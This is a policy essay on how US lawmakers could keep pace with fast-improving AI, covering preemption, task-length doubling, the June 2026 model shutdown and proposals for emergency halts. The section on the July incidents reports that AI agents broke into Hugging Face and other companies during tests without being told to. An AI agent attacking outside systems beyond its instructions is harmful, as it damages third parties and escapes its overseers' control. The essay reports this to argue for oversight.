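One possible compromise is for Congress to standardize the paperwork and set only minimum safety requirements. It could create one reporting form, one set of definitions and one place to file, and stop states from demanding the same information in a different format. States could still require a deeper audit or a faster warning. Labs would save some of the cost they complain about, and states would give up little that improves safety. Schruers said in the debate that "preemption for its own sake is not really an objective", so his association would be a good group to test the offer with.

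## Keep up with fast-moving capabilities

Any bargain over preemption will take months to negotiate, and the models it covers will change in the meantime. The British technology scholar David Collingridge explained why timing is hard in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, a government can change its course easily but doesn't know what harm it will do. Once the harm is clear, so many people depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. In one of his examples, oil companies had built refineries to make leaded petrol, and carmakers had designed engines for it, long before governments were ready to restrict it.

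The pacing problem is the gap that opens when a technology changes faster than the institutions that govern it. A wide gap makes the Collingridge dilemma worse. Suppose businesses come to depend on a new kind of model a year after the first clear evidence that it is dangerous. A legislature could restrict the model while few people would miss it if it acted within six months, but not if it took two years.

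In June 2026, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* used the dilemma to explain why Anthropic had at first asked only for transparency laws. In 2023 and 2024, the company thought AI might one day help people make biological weapons, but it didn't know how the risk would appear or how to test for it. A detailed law might have created pointless work and missed the worst dangers. Anthropic had already had this problem with its own safety policy. Amodei writes that when a company fixes its requirements in advance, the ones that matter little can take up 95% of the compliance work, while some of the biggest risks are left out. AI developers have an interest in light early rules, but this example is more convincing because Anthropic wrote the requirements itself.

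### How far models move while a bill does

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, tracks progress by the length of the tasks a model can finish. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and uses those times to estimate each model's time horizon. A model with a time horizon of one hour succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person an hour.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) puts the doubling time for the length of tasks models can finish at roughly four months. Dividing the months between a bill's introduction and its first binding duty by that figure gives the number of doublings during lawmaking. Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, and its successor, SB 53, took effect in January 2026, about 23 months later. At that rate, task length doubled nearly six times, so models could finish tasks about 50 times longer.

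Other published estimates are quite different. METR's own are in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). AISI, the British testing institute, gives another in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), using tasks that models complete 80% of the time.

| Doubling time | Source | Doublings in 23 months | Increase in task length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | METR, models since 2024 | 7.9 | More than 200 times |
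| 4 months | Anthropic | 5.8 | About 50 times |
| 4.2 months | AISI, at 80% success | 5.5 | About 45 times |
| 131 days | METR, models since 2023 | 5.3 | About 40 times |
| 7 months | METR, models from 2019 to 2025 | 3.3 | About 10 times |

METR's measurements suggest that the slowest rate understates progress over this period. GPT-4, still one of the best models when Wiener introduced SB 1047, had a horizon of about 3.5 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released five weeks before SB 53 took effect, had a horizon of 320 minutes, about 90 times as long. METR corrected its method in March 2026 and lowered recent measurements by up to 20%, but even a 20% reduction would leave Opus 4.5's horizon more than 70 times as long as GPT-4's.

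SB 53 by itself took just under a year, or about three doublings at four months each. The EU AI Act's duties on general-purpose models began 51 months after the European Commission proposed the act in April 2021, or about seven doublings even at the old seven-month rate. The original proposal had no separate duties for such models, and legislators added them during the negotiations.

The newest readings are the least reliable because METR has few tasks long enough to challenge the best models. In May 2026 it gave Claude Mythos Preview a horizon of at least 16 hours and warned that its current tasks can't reliably measure anything longer. METR's measure therefore can't show whether the trend sped up or slowed later in the year.

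Longer tasks don't necessarily mean greater risk, either. A model that can do two days of programming may be no better at handling a dangerous virus, and finding a serious software flaw may take only a short task. Risk also depends heavily on the developer's safeguards. The number of doublings in task length is more useful for spotting which parts of a bill will go out of date. A duty to report serious incidents works as well for a model that can do 16-hour tasks as for one that can do 3-minute tasks, but a list of required tests or a fixed computing threshold like California's does not.

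### Eighteen days in June

The executive branch reacted fastest in 2026, though not steadily. In May the White House drafted and then shelved an order for voluntary reviews of new models, as Lau and Frame report in *May 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). President Trump signed a version in early June, and within about two weeks his officials had gone much further.

According to *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026), Amazon's chief executive reportedly warned the Treasury Secretary that users could get around the safeguards on Anthropic's new Fable 5 model. Officials asked Amodei to withdraw Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5. He refused, arguing that a narrow weakness didn't justify such a broad step. The Commerce Department then used export controls to bar all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from both models. Anthropic couldn't tell in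 real time which users were foreign, so on June 12 it shut the models off for everyone. It had released Fable widely that week, according to AP's *Anthropic Said Friday it Took Its Latest AI Models Offline* (2026).

The White House first said it would let the models return only if Anthropic guaranteed that nobody could bypass the safeguards on any of its frontier models. Security experts thought that might be impossible. On June 26 the department let about 100 vetted American companies and public bodies use Mythos 5 again, and on June 30 it lifted the controls completely. Meanwhile, OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 models to vetted customers at the White House's request.

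No legislature could have acted that quickly. But developers had no published standard to meet, and the restrictions drew complaints from people who rarely agree. Brad Carson, who wants stricter regulation, warned against letting ad hoc executive action replace clear standards. Dean Ball, who was about to join OpenAI, said the government's requirements "change constantly and are always a secret, even to the administration itself". Four House members from both parties demanded to know the legal basis for the restrictions. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* called the result a de facto licensing scheme.

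Entrenchment also came faster than Collingridge might have expected. Legion LegalTech, a legal technology company, sued the government, claiming that losing access had caused "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm to its developers in Canada. The company had reason to exaggerate in court, but if even part of its claim was true, regulators may have only days before customers depend on a new model.

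### The July incidents and the employees' letter

On July 16 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and software, disclosed that someone had broken into its systems. Five days later OpenAI said that its own AI agents had done it during a test. On July 30 Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three companies during tests. Nobody was hurt, but legislators now had real cases of AI agents attacking outsiders without being told to.

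Congress reacted within days. On July 21, Senator Mark Warner introduced a bill on testing models before release, according to *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Two days later, House members introduced the AI Kill Switch Act and the FRONTIER Act, whose sponsors had published an earlier draft in June. Bloomberg reported that the White House was considering an independent regulator modelled on the body that oversees American stockbrokers.

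Congress then ran into procedural obstacles. In mid-September, the House had one working week left before it broke for the midterms. Senate Republicans blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). By December there was still no clear consensus on what a final law should contain (AP, *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*, 2026).

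The people building the models had become more worried too. On July 28, 1,134 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier" (The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*). Amodei signed it, and the number of signatories soon passed 1,200. They wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" (quoted in Fortune, 2026), and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

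The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that the signatories did not ask for a pause. The letter asked only for the means to slow down later, so someone who opposed slowing down that summer could still have signed it. That probably explains how it attracted so many signatures, but it also means the signatures are weak evidence of support for any particular limit.

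### Developers ask for limits

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes why the labs wanted help from Washington. Every lab might prefer that they all slow down, but a lab that slows down alone loses ground to its rivals. A law could solve this by binding them all at once.

On September 9 OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules, according to Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026). OpenAI had already argued for federal rules when it opposed SB 1047, so this was not a complete reversal. At that time, asking for federal rules was an easy way to avoid a state law, but by September 2026 Congress had several bills before it.

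Three days later Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that developers must improve their models more slowly. He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak for researchers to learn much about controlling powerful ones. He had changed his mind about speed because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI, and because the Hugging Face attack had shown a large group of agents working together against targets nobody had given them. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group could do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

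His plan had three steps. Each lab would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Labs in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with help from their governments. Democracies would then try to reach agreements with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to giving outside evaluators this access and left the other two steps to wider negotiation.

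Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed the same day and promised to match that commitment. Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the essay but made no similar promise. Musk added that research was unlikely to slow down, although companies could keep new capabilities from the public (Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*). Withholding products would not prevent incidents during testing, which is when the July attacks happened.

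President Trump rejected the calls. On September 14 he wrote that strong regulation would drive the industry into "oblivion and bankruptcy", and he called the idea that AI would destroy the world a "hoax", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). House Speaker Mike Johnson said AI legislation couldn't be rushed. Two weeks later Trump signed the voluntary White House accord with the same executives.

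Others doubted that the labs should set the pace at all. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that competition was dangerous but noted that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. Four subscribers to AI products also sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's company, alleging that a coordinated slowdown broke antitrust law. The lawsuit gives Congress leverage. If labs want legal permission to slow down together, Congress could require outside testing in return.

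Anthropic's own bill showed how much detail remained to settle. *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic circulated a draft that month that let the Commerce Department seek a court order against a model, but only where the danger was foreseeable and "imminent". The harm would have to be about as large as in SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk (over 50 people killed or badly hurt, or $1 billion in damage) and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that had escaped its developer's control. Safety advocates said the draft was weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Anthropic promised to change the draft's preemption clause and reconsider the thresholds.

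The word "imminent" brings back the Collingridge dilemma. The July attacks did far less than $1 billion of damage, so the department would have had to persuade a judge that something far worse was about to happen. By the time it had the evidence to do so, it might have been too late for a halt to help.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei went beyond testing and audits and proposed speed limits to stop AI from fully taking over its own improvement. He still thought stopping AI development was neither feasible nor desirable.

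### Keep a bill ready for a crisis

A sponsor who can't pass a bill today can still finish drafting it and wait for its opponents to change their minds. This is how the United States came to require safety testing for medicines. A bill to strengthen the food and drug law had been stuck in Congress since 1933. In autumn 1937, the liquid medicine Elixir Sulfanilamide killed more than 100 people. Its manufacturer had not tested it for toxicity, and no law required this. Legislators added a requirement that manufacturers show a new drug was safe before selling it, and Congress passed the bill in June 1938.

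The danger of overreach is greatest when legislators are frightened. The USA PATRIOT Act, which President Bush signed 45 days after the attacks of September 11, 2001, included surveillance powers that officials had wanted for years. The National Security Agency later used one of them to collect records of Americans' phone calls in bulk, and the public learned of this only in 2013. By then, Congress had extended that power's expiry date several times.

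Sponsors can reduce this risk by publishing the bill in quiet times, when critics have months to find its faults. They should also prepare separate bills for different emergencies, so that a cyberattack doesn't become an excuse to pass unrelated rules. The new House AI caucus could help because it plans to assess the causes of AI incidents and advise Congress on a response, according to Lau and colleagues.

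But a ready bill still needs a shock big enough to move the people blocking it. The July incidents led to several bills but no federal statute.

### Let an agency update the details

A legislature can put a duty in the statute and let an agency change the tests and thresholds. The European Commission, for instance, can change the computing threshold in the EU AI Act, and the change takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states object, normally within three months. That is shorter than the recent doubling time, though the Commission also needs time to prepare the change.

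An agency can make mistakes faster too. If it requires a test that turns out to measure nothing useful, every lab has to run it. A future administration could use the same power to loosen the rules. Courts might strike down a change if they decide the legislature never clearly allowed it.

The statute should therefore say what the agency may change, let it tighten the rules as well as loosen them, and require it to publish its evidence. An automatic review every six months would prevent outdated tests from staying in place just because nobody asked about them.

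### Emergency powers that expire

The June restrictions worked like an emergency power without the usual protections. They had no public test for when they applied, and they would have stayed in force until officials chose to lift them. A better law would let an official halt a model for a short period, such as 14 days, and require written reasons from the start. The halt would end unless a judge agreed to extend it. Anthropic's draft would have reversed this order, with legal arguments before the halt, so a dangerous model could have stayed in use in the meantime.

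Whether a short halt is worthwhile depends on its cost and the harm it might prevent. If stopping a model for two weeks costs its users and developer $1 billion, and the feared disaster would cost $100 billion, the halt pays for itself when it has more than a 1% chance of preventing the disaster. Nobody can estimate that chance precisely, which is one reason to keep the first halt short.

An expiry date does little to limit a power if the person who holds it can renew it. Under a 1976 law, a national emergency in the United States ends after a year unless the president extends it. Presidents have kept extending the emergency that Jimmy Carter declared over the Iran hostage crisis in 1979. Someone other than the official who ordered the halt should have to approve any extension.

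Courts may end an emergency rule early if its legal basis is unclear. In November 2021, OSHA issued a temporary emergency standard requiring large employers to make their workers get vaccinated against COVID-19 or take regular tests. The Supreme Court blocked the rule about ten weeks later because it thought Congress had not given OSHA power over such a broad public health question. Export controls are a similarly awkward basis for halting an AI model whose weaknesses also endanger Americans, so the power to halt models needs its own statute.

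Political misuse is harder to prevent. In June officials decided which companies could use a model, and a president could use the same power against a lab that had criticised him. Amodei's June essay asks for protection against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Requiring an independent evaluator to confirm the danger within a few days would help, provided the White House can't replace the evaluator.

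### Build the capacity to regulate first

Winter and Bullock, in *Radical Optionality*, recommend that governments prepare to regulate before deciding how much regulation they need. Governments would start by improving their information through measures such as developer reports, protected channels for whistleblowers, and arrangements to share findings with allies. They would also build testing capacity and publish voluntary standards for protecting model weights. Winter and Bullock argue that these steps would cost taxpayers money but put a negligible burden on companies.

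Their argument assumes that transformative AI could arrive within about ten years, that its benefits will probably exceed its risks, that it will need some governance, that nobody yet knows the best way to govern it, and that institutions take a long time to build. The last assumption matters most, because if a government could create a competent regulator in a month, it would lose little by waiting.

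Hiring testers seems to be quicker than writing binding rules. Britain set up AISI within a year, but the US rules on reporting cyberattacks were unfinished four years after Congress ordered them. In October 2026, three months after the Hugging Face attack, three federal agencies published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during training and testing.

Government capacity to keep up with AI costs little compared with what is at stake. According to Lau, Frame and Lennett's *January 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026), the federal funding package for 2026 set aside at least $55 million for related work on measuring AI, on top of CAISI's roughly $10 million. By comparison, the two main AI super PAC networks together spent at least $117 million on the midterms.

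Radical optionality risks the least backlash of any early action because opponents have to concede the least. But testing capacity does little good if officials keep the findings secret, as they did with CAISI's, and an office that knows a model is dangerous can't stop its release without legal authority. Winter and Bullock also understate how much mandatory testing, which they include, would burden companies. A legislature should fund testers now and grant the power to halt a model in the same bill, even if nobody expects to use that power soon.

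### Act now or wait for more agreement?

The case for acting without consent is that some harms can't be undone. A government can't recover a dangerous model's weights once copies have spread. If Amodei's estimate was right, a much more damaging attack could become possible between March and September 2027. The new Congress first meets in January 2027, and if it took as long as California did, the first duties under its law would take effect in December 2028. Even if the attack became possible a year later than he estimated, Congress would still be late. Most Americans wouldn't object to faster action, since 64% said in a September 2026 AP-NORC poll that AI was developing too fast.

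Waiting has a better record than its critics admit, though. Many detailed rules written in 2023 would have required tests for the wrong things. OpenAI and Anthropic came to support outside audits without a federal law requiring them. Early action without consent has also been easy to reverse, as happened with Biden's reporting order. And if officials use a power badly the first time, they may find it harder to get again.

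Waiting made sense for detailed technical requirements, which improve as researchers learn more. It made much less sense for hiring testers or requiring incident reports, because legislators need the information these provide to decide anything else.

A sponsor can weigh the benefit of negotiating a rule for longer against the harm from delaying it. Suppose the rule is worth 100 if it survives and nothing if opponents repeal it. If it passes now, it has a 60% chance of surviving, so its expected value is 60. Six more months of talks would raise that chance to 75%. Waiting is worthwhile only if the delay reduces the rule's value by less than 20%, because a 75% chance of 80 is also worth 60.

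| Chance of survival now | Chance after six more months | Largest loss worth accepting |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 65% | 8% |
| 60% | 75% | 20% |
| 60% | 90% | 33% |
| 80% | 90% | 11% |

Delaying a rule by six months loses 5% of its value if it would be equally useful every month for ten years, so waiting is worthwhile in every row. The same delay loses 25% of the value of a list of tests that will be out of date in two years, so waiting is worthwhile only in the third row. This assumes the talks don't weaken the rule, and if they do, the sponsor has to subtract that loss as well.

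Few sponsors will know these probabilities, but they can apply some simpler tests before agreeing to another round of talks:

1. Ask the main opponent for a text they would accept, with a deadline of two weeks. If they won't write one, more talks are unlikely to win them over.
2. Compare the last two drafts. If the newer one is weaker and nobody has changed sides, stop making concessions.
3. Work out how quickly you could correct a mistake. A legislature can repeal a reporting duty with little lasting damage, but it can't easily revive a start-up that went bankrupt during a six-month ban.
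4. Find out who could cancel the rule and how soon. If a court or a new president would probably do so before the rule had any effect, it is better to keep looking for support.
5. Check what the delay is for. Waiting three months for the results of a test that could change votes is reasonable. If nobody can name the evidence they are waiting for, hold the vote.
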